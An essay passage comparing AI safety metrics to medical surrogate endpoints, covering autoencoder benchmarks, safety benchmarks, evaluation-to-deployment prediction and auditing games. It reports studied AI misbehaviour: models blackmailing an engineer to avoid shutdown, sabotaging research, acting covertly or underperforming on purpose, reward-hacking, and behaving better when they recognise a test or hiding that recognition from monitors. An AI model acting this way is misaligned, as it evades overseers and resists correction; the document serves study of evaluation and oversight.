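An autoencoder can score well on both reconstruction and sparsity without being useful. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary stores a separate feature for every possible snapshot of a model's activations. It would rebuild each snapshot perfectly from a single active feature, but an engineer would learn nothing from reading those features.

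A subtler failure, called feature absorption, occurs in practice. Suppose a passage mentions a pig. A sensible dictionary would use one feature for pigs and another for mammals. The autoencoder can improve its sparsity by adding the mammal information to the pig feature and making the mammal feature represent "mammals except pigs". It then rebuilds the snapshot just as well with one active feature instead of two, but an engineer who used the mammal feature to detect mammals would miss every pig. The gaps are usually less regular, so a feature for words that start with S might work on 95 percent of them and fail on an arbitrary 5 percent.

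Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on two small open models and scored each on eight measures. Some of the measures resemble practical tasks. In one, researchers edit features to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan, then check whether it still associates Paris with the French language. Another uses a classifier that was meant to recognise people's professions but has also learned to rely on gender. Researchers switch off the few features most related to gender and check whether the classifier recognises professions more accurately.

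On the larger of the two models, the Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, ranked fifth of seven on reconstruction when few features were active. Yet in the usual range of sparsity, it did best on five of the eight measures. A team that chose its autoencoder by reconstruction would have rejected the design that did best on most of the other tasks.

The reconstruction score still seems useful for identifying a poor design, though not for ranking the good ones. The oldest design was the worst at reconstruction, and all the others beat it on four of the more demanding measures. The best design may also depend on the model. Matryoshka's advantage on the gender task disappeared on the smaller model, perhaps because that model represents concepts such as professions only weakly.

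As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 features to 65,000, reconstruction generally improved, but absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka. High-dose epoetin is the closest medical case, because more of the treatment improved the marker while patients did worse. The match is loose because epoetin probably harmed patients through a mechanism separate from the marker, whereas absorption is itself a way to get a better sparsity score. Training also repeatedly adjusts the autoencoder to improve that score, while a drug is not itself altered during treatment to improve the marker.

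Testing time is a weaker excuse for relying on the marker here than in medicine. Karvonen and colleagues designed their tests to take no more than an hour or two per autoencoder, whereas CAST took years.

### Comparison with simpler tools

Even the best sparse autoencoder is worth using only if it does something that a tool needing less compute can't. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether sparse autoencoders could help to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. They compared the autoencoders with linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the model's raw internal activity. The probes did better and needed little compute to run. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

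Linear probes work best with many correctly labelled examples, so autoencoders might have an advantage when examples are scarce or mislabelled. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested such conditions and found that classifiers built on autoencoder features did not consistently beat simpler classifiers. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that newer autoencoder designs had improved reconstruction at a given sparsity without a matching improvement on this task. It suggests that reconstruction may be a poor proxy for the tasks researchers care about.

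Some earlier studies had found autoencoders useful for removing bias from classifiers and for finding undesirable features in a model that scores other models' answers. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* argues that each of these studies examined a single example in detail, and that some compared the autoencoder with weak alternatives. The choice of comparison makes a large difference. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, every autoencoder clearly beat a classifier restricted to a few raw channels of the model's activity. That is roughly like testing a drug against a placebo, whereas a comparison with a full linear probe is more like testing it against an established drug.

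The negative results mostly concern concepts that researchers could name in advance. An autoencoder might still help them find problems they had not thought to look for, which a probe trained on labelled examples can't do. This is a reasonable defence of autoencoders, but for a different use, and a good reconstruction score doesn't show that an autoencoder is suited to that use either.

### Newer interpretability research

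*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested the reconstruction score on artificial data whose true features the researchers had chosen. The autoencoders scored 71 percent on reconstruction but recovered only 9 percent of the true features. As in Sasieni and colleagues' simulated screening trials, the researchers knew the right answer, but simulated data may not resemble real data. In this case, a real model's features may differ from the artificial ones.

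The paper also compared autoencoders on real models with versions in which researchers had set either the features or the pattern of their activity at random and kept it fixed. These versions matched fully trained autoencoders on interpretability scores. Typically, an AI judge produces such scores by describing a feature and then trying to predict which passages will activate it. If partly random features score as well, a high score is little evidence that training has found the model's real concepts.

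Reconstruction has worked better as a metric for a different tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe a snapshot of a model's activations in words, and a second copy to rebuild the snapshot from that description alone. The training doesn't directly reward accurate or readable descriptions, but on three of Anthropic's Claude models the descriptions became more informative as training went on. AI agents that used the tool also beat the alternatives on a benchmark that required investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

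This is probably because both copies, unlike a sparse autoencoder, start out fluent in English, so an informative description is an easy way to pass the snapshot along. But progress during one tool's training, like a dose-response curve for one drug, doesn't show that a rival tool with a higher reconstruction score would give better descriptions.

Both large interpretability teams have changed their priorities. Nanda (2025) argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team should test its methods on objective proxy tasks connected to specific safety goals. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, from fully reverse-engineering models to research that could help safety work within 18 months. Both teams are in effect replacing a distant proxy with one closer to the target, as a cancer researcher does when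 switching from response rate to progression-free survival.

### Training on cases like the test

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which an AI agent works towards a goal inside a fictional company and gets the chance to do something clearly wrong to achieve it. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. It measured the misbehaviour rate across three such tests: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

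| Training data | Amount (tokens, or pieces of words) | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that avoid the wrong act | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

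The last training set is much less like the tests, because it consists of conversations in which a person asks for advice and the model has no opportunity to do anything wrong itself. Training on this set produced the same rate with about a twenty-eighth of the data.

The team then ran a broader automated audit that had not guided the training. Training on similar dilemmas had almost eliminated misbehaviour on the original tests but did not reduce it in the audit. The model trained on advice did best in the audit's overall category for misaligned behaviour.

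Two models had nearly the same misbehaviour rate on the tests, but their audit results depended on how Anthropic had trained them. This violates Prentice's main criterion, that the outcome should not depend on treatment once the marker is known. A misbehaviour rate of 1 percent therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how the model was trained.

Fleming and DeMets' causal diagrams also include a treatment that changes the marker without affecting the disease. In AI, a metric can also improve without its target because the training data contains close copies of the test, a cause with no real equivalent in a drug trial. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

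Anthropic saw the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it released. Anthropic trained the model on dilemmas similar to the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

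Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked better because it taught the model reasons rather than just correct actions. To produce the data, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. The misbehaviour rate after training was 1 percent with the rewriting step and 19 percent without it, which supports their explanation. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

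These results are encouraging, but the researchers watched the test scores while working through many versions of their data, so some of the improvement may come from choosing versions that scored well. The audit is better evidence, though it covers a limited set of failures, and Anthropic was assessing its own models with its own tools. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

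Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true if the advice data worked but researchers can't yet reliably repeat that success. Researchers should therefore not assume that a new training method generalizes when their only evidence is a good test score.

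### Training against several tests at once

A team that can't avoid training towards its tests could at least use more of them. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, the agents tried to improve a small model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

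(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9 would get 0.75, the share of the possible improvement it achieved. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that achieved 80 percent of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero, although its arithmetic mean would be 53 percent. The evaluation also disqualified methods that clearly reduced the model's general ability.

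Each failure had one further benchmark that the agents never saw. The best-scoring methods outperformed the untrained model on this benchmark in all ten cases. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also reduced nearly all the failures in simulated conversations with Petri, an auditing system, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

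Results on Petri also improved as the benchmark scores rose. This comparison is about as close as AI safety research has come to the graphs in which statisticians plot each drug trial as one point. But the points here are less independent than drug trials, because the agents copied and extended one another's methods on the same small model.

Kutasov and colleagues' result fits the contrast between one benchmark and several. A shortcut that passes one test is less likely to pass four others that measure the failure differently. But agreement between markers does not prove that the target improved. Torcetrapib improved both HDL and LDL cholesterol without benefiting patients.

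According to Anthropic, the agents achieved 85 percent of the possible improvement on deception, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. This comparison favors the agents because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, whereas the humans submitted ideas without a chance to revise them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They later retitled the work *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, which is more accurate because the experiment covered only failures that someone already knew how to measure.

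### Knowledge that a model hides

Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous information, such as how to carry out a cyberattack. They usually measure success by how far the model's accuracy drops on a set of questions about the subject. The target is to remove the information from the model, because someone might later recover anything that remains.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly available models that developers had trained to forget material about cybersecurity. They compared individual neurons before and after the training to find out why accuracy had fallen and whether the models still contained the facts. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

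This is close to FDA's example of the fever-reducing drug and the infection. But an infection does damage whether or not anyone measures the fever, while hidden knowledge is dangerous only if someone extracts it. Hiding it may therefore have some value against a casual user, but a developer can't tell from a low score on the questions how much protection remains against a determined user.

### Tests that the model recognises

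Unlike a heartbeat counted in a drug trial, an AI model can often tell that it is being tested, from an implausible story or an oddly convenient opportunity to misbehave, and may behave better as a result. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness."

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported on training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for instance by secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The training taught models to reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training cases, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered this reasoning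 to make the models more aware of a test, and more common when they altered it to make the models less aware. The researchers could not rule out that awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

Simple arithmetic shows how large such an effect could be. If a model recognises a share *p* of its tests, misbehaves at rate *a* when it does and at rate *u* when it doesn't, the measured rate is

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *u*

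Here is an invented case in which training changes only how often the model recognises a test:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the model recognises | 20% | 80% |
| Misbehaviour in recognised tests | 1% | 1% |
| Misbehaviour in other tests | 10% | 10% |
| Measured misbehaviour | 8.2% | 2.8% |

Measured misbehaviour falls by two thirds, but the model would still misbehave about 10 percent of the time in real use, where there would seldom be signs of a test.

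Awareness of being tested probably doesn't explain all of the o3 result. For awareness alone to have reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 13 to 0.4 percent, the model would have had to recognise at least 97 percent of the tests after training, if it was equally likely to recognise each one. But a much lower share would be enough if it mainly recognised the tests in which it would otherwise have misbehaved. Those may well be the easiest to recognise, because a test of misbehaviour has to offer a temptation.

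To separate the two effects, researchers need to change a model's awareness of being tested without changing the test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* takes its main example from Anthropic's attempt to do this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers suppressed the model's representation of being tested by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity as it runs. Nanda notes that this simple method worked better than more complex ones. In some tests the steered model misbehaved more than the ordinary one, so the ordinary model's score had been somewhat too favourable.

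Steering has side effects, as drugs do. A steered model may behave worse because the intervention has disturbed something other than its awareness. Steering the model in unrelated directions helps test this explanation, because if general disturbance is the cause, those directions should also make its behaviour worse.

The nearest medical parallel is that some patients take their blood pressure pills regularly only in the days before an appointment. Their readings at the clinic look good, but they are poorly protected against a stroke the rest of the year. Doctors can get around this by measuring blood pressure at home for a day or counting how many prescriptions a patient has collected. AI developers can examine how a model behaves with real users, but they can't safely give it real opportunities to cause a disaster.

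Another proxy is a model's written reasoning, which researchers have often used to tell whether the model recognises a test. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They checked these findings with independent methods. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A newer model that mentions tests less often may therefore recognise just as many.

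## Statistical studies of AI evaluations as stand-ins for real outcomes

The autoencoder and blackmail experiments each covered a handful of techniques. To learn whether a metric is reliable more generally, researchers have to compare many results, as the FDA did with the myeloma trials. Several 2026 studies do this for AI safety metrics, but most compare finished models and don't test any technique.

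### What safety benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81 percent) test only for known risks, and just two test for unanticipated failures. A pass or fail rate is the main or only score in 166 (79 percent). Only 36 distinguish more serious harms from less serious ones, so on most of the others, writing an insult lowers a model's score as much as explaining how to make a poison.

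Yu and colleagues also object to chains of proxies, such as from refusal rate to harmful help to actual harm, because a change in the first need not produce a proportional change in the last. As a partial fix, they propose multiplying the share of requests a model complies with by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, refused 97.8 percent of self-harm requests on one benchmark and 84.8 percent of sexual ones. In a public collection of real chats, sexual requests made up 5.93 percent of the total and self-harm requests 0.05 percent. If the same refusal rates held in those chats, the model would comply with about 900 sexual requests and one self-harm request per 100,000 chats. (The paper's figure for sexual content is lower, but doesn't match its own inputs.) This estimates exposure better than the refusal rate alone, but it leaves out severity, and the one answer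 about self-harm could easily do more harm than the 900 others.

Some safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model, then correlated it with the models' safety scores. MT-Bench, a test of how well answers match human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability, higher than the average correlation of about 0.68 among the capability tests. A company could raise its MT-Bench score by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, the practice the paper's title refers to. More capable models may be safer in some respects because they make fewer careless mistakes, but that improvement should not be credited to a safety technique.

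Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order. But correlations between benchmarks on the same subject were often close to zero or negative for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content. The scoring format (multiple choice, for example, or an AI judge) predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than their subject did. When scored by accuracy, BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. A typical BBQ question mentions a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it through prejudice or through poor reasoning. Weak agreement between benchmarks means that a good score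 on one is weak evidence about the others. It doesn't prove that the benchmarks are badly made, because "bias" may cover several unrelated tendencies.

The same problem affects benchmarks for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran three of these benchmarks on the same 18 models and got three different rankings. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the text it reads, and R-Judge tests whether it can tell safe from unsafe behaviour in records of other agents. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4 percent of the harmless records as safe, the lowest share of any model.

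Another flaw in R-Judge's headline score is that always answering "unsafe" would outscore five of the 21 models that completed the test. About 53 percent of the records are unsafe, so this strategy would score 0.69 out of 1.

Wang and colleagues also nearly drew a false conclusion from a small sample. Among the first seven models, those better at recognising harmless records seemed to be less safe on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

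Even a single benchmark can mix several traits. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined four datasets that seem to measure a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Almost every model passed almost every item on three of them, so those three are useless for comparing current models. On the fourth, HarmBench, the study used part of the results from 81 models to predict the rest. Predictions based on three separate tendencies were clearly better than predictions based on one. The three were refusing direct requests, refusing requests embedded in a longer scenario, and refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. A quarter of the items are about copyright, so a developer could raise the overall score noticeably by training a model not to recite song lyrics.

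### Why agreement across models is not enough

Even if a benchmark had none of these faults and ranked models exactly by how much harm they cause in real use, a technique that raises the score would not necessarily reduce harm.

A careful developer may train its model to refuse harmful requests, filter its training data, employ more testers and watch for abuse. Its models would score well and cause little harm, and the benchmark would rank them correctly. A rival could train a model on requests like those in the benchmark, do none of the other work and get the same score. Each model is like a patient in a medical study, and the correlation between score and harm across models is an individual-level association. Like the link between extra heartbeats and deaths seen before CAST, it can't show what happens when someone sets out to change the score.

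Comparing very different things can even create an association that exists nowhere in the data that matter. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives an example with two classes of change to an AI product. Within each class, a change's effect on the metric is unrelated to its effect on users, and both effects have a variance of 1. One class lowers both by 3 points on average and the other raises both by 3. If an analyst pools the classes, the gap between them adds 9 to each variance and creates a covariance of 9, so

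R² = 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81

The metric looks excellent, but it can't be used to distinguish good changes from bad ones within either class. Schultzberg calls validation across models the extreme case of this mistake, because the models differ enormously in ability, while the decision is usually about a small change to one of them.

### Trial-level association for AI products

Schultzberg works at Spotify, and his question is commercial. A company can test a change to an AI product on stored tasks in an afternoon, or run a live experiment in which randomly chosen users get the new version. When can it skip the live experiment? He argues that the usual evidence for an evaluation doesn't answer this, and separates four claims that people tend to run together:

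| Claim | What researchers compare | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level | Single answers | Whether an AI judge agrees with human graders |
| Cross-system | Whole models | Whether models that score higher are the ones people prefer |
| Unit-level | Users within one experiment | Whether a change affects users only through the metric (Prentice's criterion) |
| Trial-level | Many changes | Whether changes that raise the metric more also help users more |

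Only the trial-level claim supports skipping the experiment. It is what drug statisticians call trial-level association, with each product change treated as a trial.

Schultzberg proves that the unit-level and trial-level claims are independent by constructing a case of each without the other. In one case, every change raises the metric by 1 or 2 points and affects users only through the metric, so Prentice's criterion holds perfectly. But a higher metric helps users in half of the changes and hurts them in the other half, regardless of how much it rose, so a company can't predict from a 2-point rise whether users will benefit. For example, one change might lengthen answers that were too short, and another might lengthen answers that were already too long.

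In the opposite case, each change has exactly the same average effect on the metric as on the outcome, so the metric is a perfect guide to average effects. But each user's metric is noisy, so among users with the same reading, those who got the change still have better outcomes, and Prentice's criterion fails. Researchers usually can't check the criterion for AI evaluations, because the metric comes from stored tasks and the outcome from live users, so no person or task has both measurements.

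### Noise that hides a real link

To estimate the trial-level association, a company needs a log of past changes that records the measured effect of each on the metric and on users. Both measurements contain random error, which makes the association look weaker than it is.

Schultzberg's running example is an AI assistant for customer support. The metric is the share of stored tickets that it resolves correctly, and the outcome is the share of real customers whose problem stays solved. Across changes, the true effects on the metric have a variance of 4 (in squared percentage points), and measurement error adds 1. The reliability of the metric, meaning the share of the observed variance that is real, is 4/5 = 0.8. True effects on customers vary much less, with a variance of 0.09, and the error in a typical live experiment adds another 0.09, for a reliability of 0.5. If the true R² is 0.6,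 the company will observe

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A manager who saw 0.24 might abandon a useful metric. Random error similarly obscured a valid marker in the simulated cancer screening trials.

Subtracting the known error variances before calculating R² corrects this. In the example, the covariance between the two effects is about 0.465, and independent errors don't change it. R² is the square of that covariance, 0.216, divided by the product of the two variances. It is 0.24 with the observed variances (5 × 0.18) and 0.6 with the true ones (4 × 0.09).

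The correction depends on the errors in the metric and the outcome being independent. If a company scores the same conversations for both, one odd batch will push both in the same direction. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors raised the estimated R² from about 0.6 to 0.86, and a correlation of 0.5 raised it to 0.98.

When a team has only a modest amount of data, noise can also hide the fact that a surrogate is unreliable. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) used early signals to estimate the effect of a marketing campaign on purchases by 64,000 customers. The estimate was off by about 25 percent, and its 95 percent confidence interval contained the right answer only 7 percent of the time. A statistical check designed to detect such failures did so in only 11 percent of attempts, though it did detect the problem in a similar dataset of 14 million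 users.

### A rule to ship, test or drop a change

With the corrected figures, a company can calculate how likely a change is to harm users, given its measured effect on the metric. Schultzberg's rule is to ship the change without a live experiment if that risk is below a chosen limit, drop it if the chance of a benefit is below the same limit, and otherwise run the experiment. The cut-off for shipping is equivalent to the surrogate threshold effect in drug trials, and he uses the same term.

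With a 10 percent limit on the chance of a wrong decision, the company ships changes to the support assistant that improve the metric by at least 2.94 points and drops those that worsen it by at least 3.02. A change at the upper cut-off has a predicted benefit to customers of 0.28 points with a standard deviation of 0.22, which leaves a 10 percent chance that the true effect is zero or negative. Only 14 percent of changes qualify for shipping and 6 percent for dropping, so even with a fairly good metric, the company still has to test four out of five in live experiments. If the true R² were 0.3, it could ship fewer than 3 percent of changes without testing them.

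The rule also does not correct for errors in the AI judge's verdicts. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90 percent of good answers and 95 percent of bad ones, and a change raises the true share of good answers from 63 to 65 percent. If the new version writes in a style the judge scores lower, so that the judge correctly labels only 87 percent of its good answers, the measured share falls from 58.55 to 58.3 percent. The improvement then looks like a slight decline, and adding more tasks makes the estimate more precise without removing the error. This is a serious concern for safety work, since safety training can easily change a model's tone. Researchers can check for it by having people grade a sample of answers from both versions.

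### The rule on real experiments

Schultzberg tried the method on data from Upworthy, a media site that had tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen visitors. He had an AI judge rate how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and compared the ratings with clicks for 183 pairs of headlines. Both measurements were fairly precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.74, but the corrected R² was 0.023. The calculated threshold for shipping was an improvement of 134 points on a 100-point scale. No headline could reach it, so the rule required a live experiment for all 183 pairs.

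This example tests the rule more than it tests AI evaluations. Schultzberg knew that clarity and clicks were different goals, and a headline can attract clicks by withholding the point. The rule worked as intended because it ruled out relying on a metric that didn't predict the outcome. An ordinary check could have missed the problem by showing only that the judge agreed with human ratings of clarity.

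A larger dataset from Meta had a better result. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, compared predicted and actual effects on user engagement for 489 pairs of versions of a chatbot, from 27 live experiments. Their raw metric came from a classifier trained to predict whether a user would return within six hours. They also built a formula that combined this metric with a few other facts, including whether the new version ran on a more or less capable class of model than the old one. They then fixed the formula and applied it to 113 later comparisons:

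| Comparison | Method | Clear predictions | Confirmed | Opposite to the real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different capability class (35) | Raw metric | 32 | 1 | 31 |
| | Formula | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| Same capability class (78) | Raw metric | 40 | 23 | 0 |
| | Formula | 42 | 25 | 0 |

(In the remaining cases, the live experiment found no clear effect.)

When the models compared differed in capability, the raw metric almost always pointed in the wrong direction, and the formula corrected it. In an earlier batch, removing the information about capability brought the error back. When the models were of the same class, the formula confirmed only two more effects than the raw metric did. Most of the formula's overall success therefore comes from the information about capability, which doesn't help someone compare two ways of training the same model. The metric was still useful for models of the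 same class, and it never pointed in the wrong direction when the live result was clear. Li and colleagues recommend using it to choose which versions to test first, but basing the decision to launch one on the live experiment.

### Outcomes that disappear, and random audits

Once a company ships changes on the metric alone, it stops measuring how they affect users. In the support example, the company still runs live experiments only on changes with a measured effect between −3.0 and +2.9 points. If large gains on the metric stopped helping customers, the company would have no experimental data to show it.

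Schultzberg simulated this failure. In each period, developers propose 150 changes and the company ships about 19 without a test. Partway through, developers learn to raise the metric in ways that don't help customers. From then on, 31 percent of the shipped changes, or about six per period, bring no benefit or do harm, which is three times the promised limit. A monitor that watched the remaining live experiments detected the problem in only 1.7 percent of simulated runs.

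His remedy is to randomly select some of the changes that qualify for shipping and run a live experiment on them anyway. With 40 percent of these changes audited, the company detected the failure in 96 percent of runs, typically within three or four periods, and stopped relying on the metric. After the failure began, it shipped 23 bad changes instead of 59. The audit doesn't delay launches, because the company can release a change while withholding it from a small share of users.

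Changes have to be chosen for audit at random. If developers choose from their own changes, they will tend to pick the ones they trust, and the results will be weak evidence about the rest.

A funder that credits safety techniques for their benchmark scores could use the same method, choosing some of the credited techniques at random and paying for a slower, more realistic test of each, such as a long investigation by an outside team. This would cost much less than a confirmatory trial for every technique. But the method needs many audits. The simulated company ran about eight per period and took several periods to notice the failure. At that pace, a funder that credited 19 techniques a year and audited eight of them would need three or four years to notice a similar failure. The audit also has to measure something closer to the outcome than the original benchmark did, or it will repeat the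 benchmark's error.

Medicine lacks such audits for regular approvals based on a surrogate, so FDA may never learn that one of these surrogates has stopped working.

### What a dataset for safety techniques would need

The nearest thing to such a dataset in AI safety comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in these replies, and again in real conversations after the new model's release. Three releases gave 60 pairs of predicted and actual rates, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

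That correlation is probably high because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, which is the pooling problem again. In the most rigorous of the three tests, on GPT-5.4, the predictions were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation did better at predicting the direction of large changes. When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But it greatly underestimated one kind of cheating, called "calculator hacking", predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the real rate was 35.2.

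The user's half of each conversation came from the older model's traffic. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) argues that a comparison on fixed prompts can't by itself predict a live experiment, because people change what they ask when the model changes. For GPT-5.4, this change in users' prompts mattered less than Williams and colleagues had expected. Most of the largest errors came from an imperfect copy of the model's environment, including its tools, and engineers may be able to improve the copy.

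Still, the study compares whole releases, each of which combines many changes to training. For the question of whether a technique that improves a metric also improves behaviour, three releases are closer to three data points than to 60. A dataset that could answer it would have to meet several conditions:

- Each entry compares a model trained with a technique and the same model trained without it, on the metric and in real use.
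- The two measurements use separate conversations and, ideally, separate graders. OpenAI used the same grader before and after release, so misbehaviour that the grader overlooks would be missing from both rates.
- The techniques are of a similar kind, chosen before anyone sees the results.
- Techniques that did badly on the metric stay in. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a log that had kept only the more promising changes gave a corrected R² of 1 when the true value was 0.6.
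- There are a few hundred entries. With an error limit of 5 percent, rules estimated from 100 changes exceeded the limit in 20 percent of his simulations, and rules estimated from 400 did so in 6 percent.

No published dataset comes close to this, although AI companies may have more data in private. Anthropic tested automated researchers that tried about 150 methods, which is the right order of magnitude, but the researchers measured success with further tests, not in real use.

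Part of the reason is that the misbehaviour is rare. By the standard formula for trial size, detecting that a technique halves a misbehaviour rate of 35 per 100,000 takes about 134,000 conversations with each version of the model. Testing 200 techniques would take more than 50 million conversations, which a large company could manage. If the misbehaviour occurred once in a million conversations, testing a single technique would take about 47 million with each version.

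A company would also have to withhold each technique from some of its users. Many people would object to that for the same reason cardiologists objected to the placebo in CAST. Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid such a study, since they would be paying to train and run extra versions of a model to publish their own failure rates.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, propose that outsiders run OpenAI's simulation on public chats. Williams and colleagues found that predictions made this way were weaker but still informative. However, outsiders would need OpenAI's private chat data to check the predictions against what happened.

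A company could therefore probably build a dataset of common failures, such as a model falsely claiming to have used a tool, and use it to find which metrics predict those failures. Applying the same metrics to rare and catastrophic behaviour would extend them to a different class of outcome, of which the dataset would contain no examples.

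## Whether the drug precedent carries over to research milestones

A funder that has to choose between safety techniques this year can't wait until several hundred of them have been tested in real use. It can trust existing metrics, rely on expert judgement instead, or copy accelerated approval by giving credit for a good score on condition that a better test follows. Whether this third option would work depends on whether shared metrics help this kind of research at all, and on how closely a funder's position resembles the FDA's.

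### The dispute over progress metrics

Engineers who design AI models agree that a better design predicts text more accurately for the same amount of computing. Marks (2025) argues in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, has no comparable measure of success. As a result, Marks writes, newcomers don't know what to work on, nobody can tell which approaches are working, and the field defers to a few prominent people who disagree with one another.

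Marks works at Anthropic, and the metric he proposes comes from "auditing games" played there. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and an auditor tries to find it. A human auditor can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that can start each audit afresh. Researchers run the game many times with different tools and compare how often the agent succeeds. In Anthropic's first comparison, interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data seemed to help most. Auditing researchers would then try to build tools that raise the agent's success rate across a standard set of flawed models.

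In the comments on Marks's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo strongly disagreed. He thinks great science comes from new ways of describing the world, which can't be scored against the old ones. Nobody could have listed in advance the problems that evolution or relativity would solve, and physicists after Galileo wouldn't have known which number to try to raise. He wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, and worries that they will instead optimise a proxy that someone else designed. He thinks being unsure what to work on is the right state of mind in a confusing field, and that a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads people.

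Marks replied that he agreed about bad metrics, but was defending one particular metric, not asking people to invent metrics in general. He had arrived at this one after a lot of technical work, and he wanted critics to say what was wrong with it. He also thinks solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real.

Medicine has examples that support both of them. Heart patients would have been better off if cardiologists had never treated extra heartbeats as a marker, but HIV researchers would have struggled to compare drugs without viral load. So Marks seems right that the argument has to be about the particular metric. But that makes the weaknesses of his metric more important, and he and the other commenters list several.

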